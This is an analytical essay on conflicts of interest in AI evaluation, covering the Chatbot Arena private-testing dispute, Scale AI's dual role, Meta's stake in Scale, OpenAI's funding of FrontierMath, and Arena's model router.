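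Buyers are much less likely to detect a small distortion than a large one. No individual user could detect a 10-point lead on Arena, for example. When several models are nearly tied, a distortion of that size is enough to change which one ranks first. Reputation therefore protects buyers best against large errors that they could have found themselves.

Many pension funds and insurers face rules that depend on a bond's rating. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) note in *The Value of Ratings* that such rules might explain why ratings matter so much in bond markets, and that ratings could have large effects even if they contained no information. A rating agency can therefore keep customers who no longer trust it. Nobody has to consult Arena or Artificial Analysis before buying a model, so an evaluator that lost its reputation would probably lose business faster than a rating agency.

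In *The Credit Ratings Game*, the agency is paid only if the issuer likes the rating it offers, whereas Arena charges the same metered fee whether the model wins or loses. This removes the most direct reason to inflate a result, much as payment in advance was meant to do for bond ratings. However, the customer can still decide how many more campaigns to buy after seeing the score.

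## Private testing and withheld scores: the Chatbot Arena dispute

In April 2025 a group of researchers accused Arena of allowing a form of ratings shopping on its leaderboard, then known as Chatbot Arena. They said that a few large developers had privately tested many variants of a model and published a score only for the one they liked best. Arena did not start selling evaluations until September 2025, so the accusation was that its rules favoured some developers, not that it sold better ranks.

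### The Llama 4 submission

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, users were confused because they did not find Maverick better than models ranked below it. Arena's visitors had been voting on a version that Meta had "optimized for conversationality," not the one it released to the public.

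In an example from Surge AI, a user asked the submitted version what time it was. It replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, and did not answer the question.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". The submitted version had "Experimental" in its name, but Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for anyone to read, said it would also rank the version that the public could download, and promised to update its rules.

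The ranking was misleading because customers could not get the submitted version of the model. Nobody has shown that Arena miscounted the votes, and its visitors probably did prefer that version's answers.

### What Singh and colleagues counted

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues published a much broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Most of them worked for Cohere, which had been submitting its own models to Arena since March 2024. They had noticed that Arena showed one of these, Aya Expanse, in fewer battles than larger developers' models. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several variants privately.

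Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers used a script to look for them. From January to March 2025, the script took part in about 150 battles a day on Arena's website, for a total of 5,864. It asked both models who they were and who had trained them, then asked a trivial question and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the rankings.

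Singh and colleagues counted a model with an unfamiliar codename as Meta's if it replied "Llama, trained by Meta". They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They also found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. They could not identify the developers of 14 other models.

Language models sometimes give the wrong answer when asked who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and a model that another company built from Llama might well give Meta as its maker. Seven of Meta's 27 variants, all called "unicorn-engine" followed by a number, gave only one to four identifying replies each. But Meta would still have 20 without those seven, and Arena did not dispute the count in its reply. A more serious limit is that the three months included Meta's preparations for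 Llama 4, and a different developer might have come first at another time.

Singh and colleagues supported their other claims with several kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard | Counted, using the models' own replies |
| Developers published only their best-scoring variant | Inferred, because Singh and colleagues did not see other developers' private scores |
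| Testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points | Simulated, with an assumed spread of quality |
| Identical models can receive different scores | Measured on Arena with two copies of a Cohere model |
| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data | Estimated from published counts of battles |
| Training on Arena's data greatly improves results on Arena's prompts | Measured on a fixed test with an automatic judge |

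NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper. In the abstract listed there, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta and say only that "one provider" tested 27 variants.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

An arena rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that, if opponents are evenly matched, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. A model with 1,200 votes would therefore have a standard error of about 10 points.

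Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model under different codenames, and each receives 1,200 votes. Their scores will differ by chance. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average two standard errors above the mean, so the best copy will score about 20 points above the model's true rating, which can reorder models that are nearly tied. This selection effect is the same bias that ratings shopping produces.

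Real variants also differ in quality, so a developer that picks the highest score from 27 variants will usually get one that is both better than average and lucky. If s is the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings and e is the standard error of each score, the best score will be about 2 × √(s² + e²) points above the average variant. A fraction s²/(s² + e²) of that lead comes from better quality, and the rest is luck. The table uses a standard error of 10 points.

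| Spread of true ratings (s) | Best score's lead over the average variant | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

If Arena collects new votes after the developer has made its choice, a score computed from those votes alone is as likely to be too low as too high. On average, it will therefore include the real improvement but not the luck. In the last row, the lead would fall from 45 points to 36.

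New votes remove all of the luck from a model's score only if Arena ignores the private votes. If Arena combines the private votes with an equal number of new ones, half of the luck remains. With three times as many new votes, a quarter remains.

Singh and colleagues tested the selection effect on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Cohere could have published the higher score in each case. Part of the 38-point gap between the 32B variants probably reflected a real difference between them, but two scores are not enough to tell how much.

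### More battles and more data

Arena also showed some developers' models much more often than others'. On its busiest day in the sample, a private Google model called "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the script recorded, or 34 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached the same share. The most frequently shown model from Reka, a small developer, appeared in 5 of 151, or 3 percent.

These are peak rates, which tend to be higher for developers with many models because they have more chances of a high daily rate by luck. This is another selection effect, but with samples of 100 to 200 battles it could explain a gap of several points at most. Arena also gives new models more battles because their ratings are uncertain. Private variants count as new, so a developer that submits many of them takes battles away from models that are already public.

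Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent. The 83 models with published weights but restricted licences together received 29.7 percent, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 percent. The other 119 of the 243 public models were proprietary and received the remaining 61.4 percent. By these figures, the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one.

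Arena also stopped showing many older models. Its code listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from battles by spring 2025. These included 80 percent of proprietary models and nearly 90 percent of the others, a smaller gap than the one in data access.

Retiring models can distort a ranking when visitors' questions change, because a retired model keeps the score it earned on older questions. For instance, the share of non-English prompts rose from 24 percent in April 2023 to 44 percent in January 2025, so a good multilingual model that Arena retired early may have a score that is too low. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one halfway through could change the order of the rest.

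Battles are valuable partly because they show developers what visitors ask. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. Developers whose models run on another company's service could ask Arena for only 20 percent of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, so a developer with one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's.

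To measure how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of the time, the 30 percent copy 42.7 percent and the 70 percent copy 49.9 percent. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, in the same order.

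Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data makes a model better at Arena's prompts but not better in general. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker, because one would not expect further training on conversations of any kind to teach a model many new facts.

### Arena's defence

The Decoder reported that Arena tries to meet every request for private testing that its capacity allows. Arena says large developers submit more variants because they build more models. It ranks public models for free and never publishes a score for a model that people cannot use, so a developer cannot advertise the score of a variant it has abandoned.

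Arena also argues that choosing the variant people like best is a good use of a leaderboard. If Meta tries 27 variants and releases the one visitors prefer, its users get a better model, and a high score for that model is accurate. In the last row of the table above, four-fifths of the best variant's lead is real. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note Arena published with its reply, accuses Singh and colleagues of confusing this improvement with luck.

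This defends the score well as a description of the released model, but it is a weaker defence of the competition between developers, since one that tries 27 variants will usually beat an equally skilled rival that tries one. The defence also assumes that what Arena's visitors prefer is what other people need. Surge AI checked 500 of Arena's votes and disagreed with 52 percent, arguing that visitors reward impressive-looking answers over correct ones. However, two careful judges may disagree about half the time when the answers are nearly equal in quality, so the percentage does not show that the voters were careless.

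Arena first responded that its policy stopped developers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", because it published only the released model's score. Willison objected that this missed the point, since a developer could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished, which gives developers a reason to game the leaderboard. He also thought the public could have learned something from the missing scores about how good each developer was at building models.

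### The alleged errors

Arena listed six factual errors in the paper, and it was clearly right to dispute the claim that private testing could add 100 points to a score. Singh and colleagues got that figure from a simulation, in which they drew the true ratings of imaginary variants from a bell curve and recorded the highest. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points. They also mention a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies about 27. Neither figure came from data about real variants, so the simulation shows that testing many variants helps but not by how much.

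Arena ran its own simulation with identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for the same case, but they used an approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants. If scores follow a bell curve, the exact average gain is about 14 points. With that correction, the two sides' estimates of the effect of luck differ by only a few points. They disagree mainly about whether the gain from choosing a better variant is a distortion.

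The identical copies of Aya Vision 8B produced a similar disagreement. Arena complained that Singh and colleagues had left out the margins of error, and gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20. Chance would produce a gap of this size between two identical models, so Arena was right that it was not surprising. But the selection effect depends on this kind of chance variation. Arena added that the copies' ranks might not have differed, which is possible because its ranks account for margins of error. A reader who sorted the models by score would still have seen four others between the two copies.

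Arena also objected to the claim that open-source models had received only 8.8 percent of the data, because that figure excluded models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose licences are restrictive. It put the share of all open models at 40.9 percent. In the revised paper, the two groups of open models add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's figure. By either count, proprietary models received about 60 percent.

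The charge of favouritism is harder to settle. Arena said it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This suggests that smaller developers could get tests if they asked. But Cohere submitted its private variants to study the system, and had never submitted any before. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could submit several. Their count shows that developers used private testing very unequally, but not that Arena refused anyone.

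Arena was only partly right to reject the phrase "unstated policy". It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, so the practice was public. But in the same reply, it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants, which the earlier rules had evidently not made clear.

Arena's last objection was to a reported "112 percent" gain from training on its data, a rise in win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena pointed out that the experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an automatic judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues answer in the paper that results on ArenaHard, the test they used, have closely matched Arena's human rankings, with a correlation of 98.6 percent. That makes it a reasonable substitute, but a test can stop matching a ranking once developers train for it. The experiment is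 therefore good evidence that training on the data helps, but it does not reliably show how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

### How Arena changed its rules

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test, perhaps to three at a time. They also asked for fairer sampling, equal treatment of open and proprietary models when Arena retires them, and a public list of retired models. Arena adopted some of these changes over the following year.

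| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Arena begins a public list of models retired from battles |
| July 2025 | It limits how often a repeated prompt counts, which with related filtering removes about 10 percent of votes |
| July 2025 | It gives less weight to battles between models that appear often |
| September 2025 | It labels the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until it has enough new votes |
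| By April 2026 | It requires written confirmation that a model ranked before its official release is identical to the one the developer will release |
| July 2026 | It recalculates Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since 1 July |

In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce it. In later versions, Arena promises to release "a fraction of the data" but still says outsiders can audit the rankings.

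The "preliminary" label is the main protection against the selection effect. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had proposed applying the label only when a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and removing it after 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers every privately tested model, but the policy LMArena (2025) published that month does not specify how many new votes are needed to remove the label.

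The policy also does not state that Arena discards the private votes when it calculates the final score. If it keeps them, the score will retain some of the gain from luck. Arena estimates that gain at 11 points after 3,000 votes, and adding 2,000 new votes would leave about 7 points of it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives no reason for the recalculation of Claude Fable 5's scores, but it shows that Arena can leave out early votes. Doing so for every privately tested model would remove the gain from luck completely, but a reliable score would take longer.

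The written confirmation addresses the Llama 4 problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets developers make a model available on Arena first and have it ranked at once, if they promise to release the same model elsewhere within two weeks. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. The same policy let developers of public models choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which they could have used to make its answers more appealing to Arena's visitors. The version in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not include this permission.

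Arena still decides how often each model appears. In September 2025, a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the uncertainty of that score. By October 2026, the chance was "typically uniform", with adjustments that Arena does not specify. Arena says reweighting keeps the scores unbiased at any sampling rate. This is plausible, but the developer of a model that appears more often still receives more prompts. Arena guarantees that at least 20 percent of battles involve only public models, so up to 80 percent can include a private one.

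Arena did not adopt the two proposals that would have done most to limit private testing. As of October 2026, developers can test several variants at once, limited only by Arena's capacity, and can withdraw a variant before its rating settles. Arena reports the results only to the developer. A developer cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

Publishing every private score would reveal a developer's plans to competitors, and the developer would probably test less. A limit of three variants would have cost Arena no sales in April 2025, but a limit has become more expensive now that Arena charges for private tests by volume.

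A less demanding reform would be to publish how many variants a developer tested before each release, without their scores. A reader who knew that one model was the best of 27 and its rival the best of two could be suspicious of a narrow lead. The "preliminary" label shows that a developer tested the model privately, but not how many others it tested.

### Rivals as critics

Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, and a ninth was affiliated with the Allen Institute for AI, which also had models on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclosed that some of them had submitted models. Many of their proposals would help developers that, like Cohere, publish their models' weights and test few variants.

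The study would have been difficult without Cohere's participation in Arena. Arena had sent Cohere's models nearly 200,000 of the prompts that the researchers analysed. Cohere could also ask Arena for records of its own battles, and got more than 43,000. Only a developer could submit two copies of the same model and compare their scores. Because Cohere was a participant with a complaint about its own treatment, the researchers learned that other developers were testing multiple variants.

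The same motive may explain why one of the paper's most striking numbers was also its least reliable. Singh and colleagues featured a simulated gain of 100 points when they could have reported the effect of luck alone, which is 10 to 20 points. They also called the developers' behaviour "a new low for the AI research field", which goes beyond their evidence, since Arena allowed the tests. Arena had an equally strong motive to play down the problem. It found the flaw in the simulation, but its first response avoided the issue of unpublished scores.

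Readers can allow for a rival's motive by giving more weight to evidence that others can check. Singh and colleagues listed the codenames they had found and what each model had said about its origin, and invited developers to correct them. They took their battle counts from Arena's published data. But their explanation of why Arena treated developers differently depends on their beliefs about Arena's intentions. They suggest that the problems may have grown gradually out of concessions to large developers, an explanation that does not assume dishonesty.

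Surge AI, which criticized Arena, also competes with it, and Surge's paid graders look more valuable if Arena's unpaid visitors judge badly. Its review of 500 votes is harder to check than a list of codenames, because other graders could judge the same votes differently.

Competitors are most likely to expose a practice that hurts them. Cohere investigated after its model appeared in too few battles. Meta, Google and Amazon knew from their own tests that Arena let companies test multiple variants of a model, but they were using the arrangement and had no reason to complain.

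## Evaluators with a second interest in the outcome

An evaluator can have a reason to favour one developer's model even if no developer pays it for a test. It may sell training data to the developer, be partly owned by the developer, or share investors with it. Some evaluators also now send customers' requests to the models they rank. These conflicts of interest give an evaluator a motive to tilt results, but people can only tell whether it did so by checking the results. In most known cases, nobody has found a tilted result.

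### Selling both the training data and the test

Scale AI hires people to write and grade training data for developers, and it also runs the private SEAL leaderboards. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) pointed out that Scale advertised OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was ranking their models.

A company in this position wants its clients to do well and keep buying data, so it has an incentive to build tests around their strengths. Bansal and Maini focused more on unintentional favouritism and identified two ways it could happen.

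The first problem is that a supplier that writes thousands of tasks for training and hundreds for testing may produce similar tasks for both, especially if the same staff design them. A client's model would then have been trained on tasks like those in the test. Bansal and Maini give an example from Arena, although Arena does not supply training data in this way. They say that the developers of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, trained it on Arena conversations to raise its Arena score.

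A second problem arises when the same annotators write a client's training data and later evaluate its model. Suppose a supplier's annotators like answers that begin with a one-line summary. They write such answers for a client, and the client's model learns to imitate them. If the same people later judge that model against a rival's, they will tend to prefer the answers that resemble their own. This can happen even if no test questions have leaked and the judges don't know which model is the client's.

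Scale partly addresses the first problem by keeping models that may already have seen its prompts off the private SEAL leaderboards, but this doesn't address shared annotators. Scale's newer leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, relies on votes from the company's contributors, so the overlap could be large if many of them also produce training data.

### A simulation of shared annotators

Bansal and Maini tested the second mechanism using GPT-4o in place of one company's human annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of another's. The two models had almost equal Arena ratings at the time, so neither company had clearly better annotators.

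Each "company" answered the same 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a small Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another on Claude's (model B). Both copies answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged their answers.

| Judge | Preferred model A (trained on GPT-4o's answers) | Preferred model B (trained on Claude's answers) | Resulting ratings, A and B |
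|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 and 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 and 1040 |

Both rows use the same answers, so the difference must come from the judges. Model A leads by 7 points with one judge and trails by 81 with the other, which is a large enough gap to change the order of a leaderboard.

Bansal and Maini also calculated a "self-bias" of 12.9 percent for GPT-4o and 10.5 percent for Claude. These figures do not show that GPT-4o was the more biased judge, because both are the same difference of 93 comparisons between the judges' totals, divided by different numbers. Without a neutral judge, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap is due to each judge. Model B may have been slightly better, in which case GPT-4o favored the model it had helped train, or the models may have been equal and only Claude was biased.

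The simulation probably overstates the effect for human annotators. A single model wrote all the training answers and then judged the results, whereas a data supplier employs many people with different tastes and a large developer buys from several suppliers. Language models also tend to favour their own writing. But Bansal and Maini assumed that the companies shared no test questions with clients, so the effect could be larger with a less careful supplier. Their results apply more directly to evaluators that use language models as judges, as Artificial Analysis does.

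They did not find the effect in Scale's rankings, as they note under one of their diagrams. The evidence against Scale therefore consists of a conflict of interest and a plausible mechanism. Maini also worked for DatologyAI, a company that helps developers select training data, so one of Scale's critics had a commercial interest in the same field.

Their main recommendation was to separate the companies that help train models from those that evaluate them. Failing that, they suggested that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties.

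### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49 percent stake. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the stake carried no votes and valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new "superintelligence" unit but, according to Nguyen (2025) in *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*, kept his seat on Scale's board. He was therefore in charge of building Meta's best models while serving as a director of a company that ranked them.

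A model developer that owns part of an evaluator can have a stronger motive to cheat than one that owns all of it. Suppose a false ranking would be worth $3 million to the developer's model business but would cost the evaluator $4.5 million in expected future profit. A developer that owned the whole evaluator would lose $1.5 million by cheating. One that owned 49 percent would bear only $2.2 million of the cost and make a net gain of $0.8 million, at the other shareholders' expense. This assumes that the part-owner can make the evaluator publish the false ranking, and Meta's non-voting stake gives it no formal power to do so.

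Rival developers reacted quickly to Meta's stake in Scale AI. *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025) relayed a Reuters report that Google had planned to pay Scale $200 million that year and was now talking to Scale's competitors. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first said that the company would keep working with Scale (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*), but days later a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out.

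In *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company began winding down its work with Scale before Meta's investment because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Forbes had also reported that the wind-down had been going on for months. Scale supplied only a small part of OpenAI's data, so OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence than Google's about the effect of Meta's stake.

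Scale replied that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data, according to Data Phoenix. This addressed customers' concern, reported by Metz, that Meta might learn about its rivals' plans, since a developer's orders for training data reveal what it is trying to improve. None of the reported objections concerned the SEAL leaderboards.

Before Meta's investment, Scale AI announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute to develop new tests of advanced models. Developers could have Scale run the tests and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale described this as a system in which "independent entities conduct the technical testing". Its independence was already doubtful because it sold data to the developers it tested, and became harder to defend once Meta, one of those developers, owned nearly half the company.

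Scale opened SEAL Showdown three months after Meta's investment. There appears to be no published evidence that any of Scale's leaderboards has favoured Meta. Losing Google's business could have weakened one protection against such bias, because an evaluator has less reason to avoid offending a developer that is no longer a customer.

### Investors on both sides

Andreessen Horowitz led funding rounds at both Arena and Vals AI, and it has also invested in model developers, including xAI and Mistral. An investor with stakes in both an evaluator and a developer gains from a false ranking if the ranking adds more to the value of its stake in the developer than it takes from its stake in the evaluator.

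Suppose a fund owns 20 percent of an evaluator and 0.5 percent of a developer. If publishing a false ranking would cost the evaluator an expected $4.5 million, the fund's share of that cost is $0.9 million. The fund would gain overall only if the ranking added more than $180 million to the developer's value, which is an increase of less than 0.04 percent for a developer worth $500 billion.

A fund with stakes in several developers has a weaker motive to influence a ranking, since moving one model up pushes others down. It would also have to persuade the evaluator's managers, who own shares in the evaluator and may own none in the developer. LMArena's promise of equal treatment would also apply to developers its investors have stakes in, though no outside body appears to check whether LMArena keeps that promise.

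Nat Friedman, one of the backers that Artificial Analysis lists, joined Meta in 2025 to help lead its AI work. The size of his stake is not public. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored below OpenAI's Astra in Artificial Analysis's September comparison, so any influence he had did not put Meta first, but a single comparison cannot rule out a smaller effect.

### Developers that buy testing companies

OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, which makes software that companies use to test their own AI applications. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed. Promptfoo began as an open-source framework for evaluating prompts and model behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), and later added a commercial platform that looks for faults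 such as data leaks. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 trusted Promptfoo's tools.

OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose main product is a set of evaluation tools rather than a public ranking. A business can use such tools to choose between OpenAI's model and a rival's. The owner chooses the default tests and settings, which many users never change. A developer that controlled these defaults could give its own models a small advantage in thousands of private comparisons that no outsider would see.

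OpenAI said it would integrate the technology into Frontier, its platform for building AI agents, and continue developing the open-source project. Open code gives users some protection, because they can read it and keep using an older copy if they dislike a change, but this doesn't cover the parts that OpenAI builds into Frontier. No one has reported a change that favours OpenAI's models.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

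Epoch AI, a nonprofit, publishes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with mostly secret answers. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, most readers assumed that no developer could see the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, with a score of just over 25 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models such as GPT-4 (Fortune, 2025). The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

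In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch had not told many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email each other about the problems, so that the problems would stay out of developers' training data. Some contributors learned only from the controversy that OpenAI had paid for their work and could read it.

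Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the replies. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the source of the money until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have "negotiated harder". Epoch had told some contributors, though not systematically, that an AI company was paying, but it had not named the company.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any developer's model and publish the score, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch had asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's role before the November announcement, but received it only ahead of the o3 launch.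 It also disclosed that Friedman had paid for a pilot version.

The fifty held-out problems also caused confusion. Besiroglu had written as though the set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said it was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed the score was genuine.

### What privileged access could do

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people replied that a verbal promise was not enough, and one contributor doubted that anyone could check even a written one.

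OpenAI could also have benefited without training on FrontierMath problems, and so without breaking the promise. A developer that holds the problems can test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raise the score. Its rivals would see only the score that Epoch published for each released model. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese also denied that OpenAI had done this, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

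When Epoch tested o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* cautioned that OpenAI had not necessarily lied, because the results it published in December included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. Epoch had also used a newer version of the benchmark, with 290 problems instead of 180. The gap between OpenAI's higher score and Epoch's shows why independent runs matter, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI misused its access, since prior knowledge of the answers should have raised Epoch's score as well.

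Held-out problems provide a better test, because if OpenAI's models had learned from the problems OpenAI could see, they should do worse on the held-out ones. Epoch has published this comparison for several models. Tier 4 is the hardest part of the benchmark, and Tiers 1–3 make up the rest.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
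| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports "no evidence of over-fitting" for the GPT-5.2 Pro result. This is fair for Tier 4, where the models did better on problems that OpenAI had never received, probably because those problems happened to be easier.

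The results on Tiers 1–3 are less conclusive. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* correctly says that the 10-point difference is not statistically significant. But Epoch held out the solutions to only 53 of the 290 problems, and with so few, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 8 points. The result is compatible with no advantage or with an advantage of 20 points. OpenAI has the text of those 53 problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

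Testing a rival's model would help show whether a score gap between the two parts of Tiers 1–3 came from OpenAI's access or from a difference in difficulty. If an OpenAI model scored 10 points higher on the part OpenAI could see than on the held-out part, while a Google model scored the same on both, OpenAI's gap would look suspicious. If the Google model showed the same gap, that would mean the held-out problems were harder.

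### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they began work, and to disclose both publicly. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch has also reported how many problems and solutions OpenAI holds.

OpenAI's access has continued since the dispute. Epoch has produced harder problems for the company, which has 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4. Epoch's later benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has different terms. It consists of questions that mathematicians have not solved, and a grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences supported it. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check the answers, but has committed to offering it on uniform terms and never exclusively.

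That arrangement still relies on developers' money, but it removes the advantage a single sponsor had over its rivals. Secrecy damaged Epoch's credibility more than any measured effect on the scores did. One LessWrong commenter objected to the concealment but not to OpenAI's money or access, although several others objected mainly to the access.

### Routers that choose between ranked models

Arena used more than five million of its visitors' votes to build Max, a router that passes each request to one of several language models. Arena's *Introducing Max* reported that a version of the router, codenamed "theta-hat", had taken first place on the company's own overall leaderboard with a score of 1500.

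A router can beat every model it uses without any bias in the evaluation. Suppose one model wins 60 percent of its battles on coding and 45 percent on writing, and another does the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, each model wins 52.5 percent overall, while a router that always picks the better model for the subject wins 60 percent.

But Arena also had an advantage over rival routers, because it learned what its own voters prefer and similar voters then judged the result. This is the overlap that Bansal and Maini described, with Arena as both the supplier and the client. Max's first place is good evidence that it suits Arena's visitors, but weaker evidence that it would suit a law firm.

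Arena's *Multimodal Max* extended the router to images in May 2026. On the leaderboard for questions about images, Max led the best single model by three points, a margin that gives it an expected 50.4 percent of votes between the two. But it also answered more than 20 seconds faster. The router sent 62 percent of those prompts to one OpenAI model.

The 62 percent might look like a favour to OpenAI, which Arena has named as one of the developers it works with, but it may equally mean that the model was good and fast. Arena (2026) says that Max picks the most capable model for each prompt "with latency in mind", meaning how long the user waits. An outsider could check for bias by seeing whether Max often picks a model that is both slower and lower-rated for that kind of prompt, but would need records of individual choices.

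Routing could also give Arena a stake in which model people use. Sacra's *Arena becomes model routing infrastructure* argues that routing would replace occasional testing fees with recurring income from traffic. If a router keeps 5 percent of the price of each request, and two models answer equally well for 2 cents and 1 cent per request, the router earns $1,000 per million requests by choosing the more expensive model and $500 by choosing the cheaper one. When visitors use Max free on Arena's website, Arena instead has an incentive to choose cheap models, because it pays for the answers.

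Neither incentive requires Arena to alter the leaderboard. But once Arena routes a lot of traffic, a ranking that contradicts the router's choices could make the router harder to sell. Arena made its router, Max, the default in direct chat in May 2026, so many visitors now use it before they see a ranking.

### Staff with shares in developers

People who leave a developer for an evaluator may keep shares in their old employer. Contrary Research reports that Arena's team includes people from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, whose models Arena ranks. It does not say whether any of them still own Google shares. Ion Stoica, a founder of both Arena and Databricks, presumably holds shares in Databricks, which released its own language model, DBRX, in 2024 and so competed with the developers on Arena's leaderboard.

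Most employees would gain only small sums. Someone with $1 million of shares in a large developer would gain $1,000 if a better rank raised the company's value by 0.1 percent, and would risk their job to get it. The motive is stronger for a founder with a large stake in a small developer, because the company's value may depend more on one good result.

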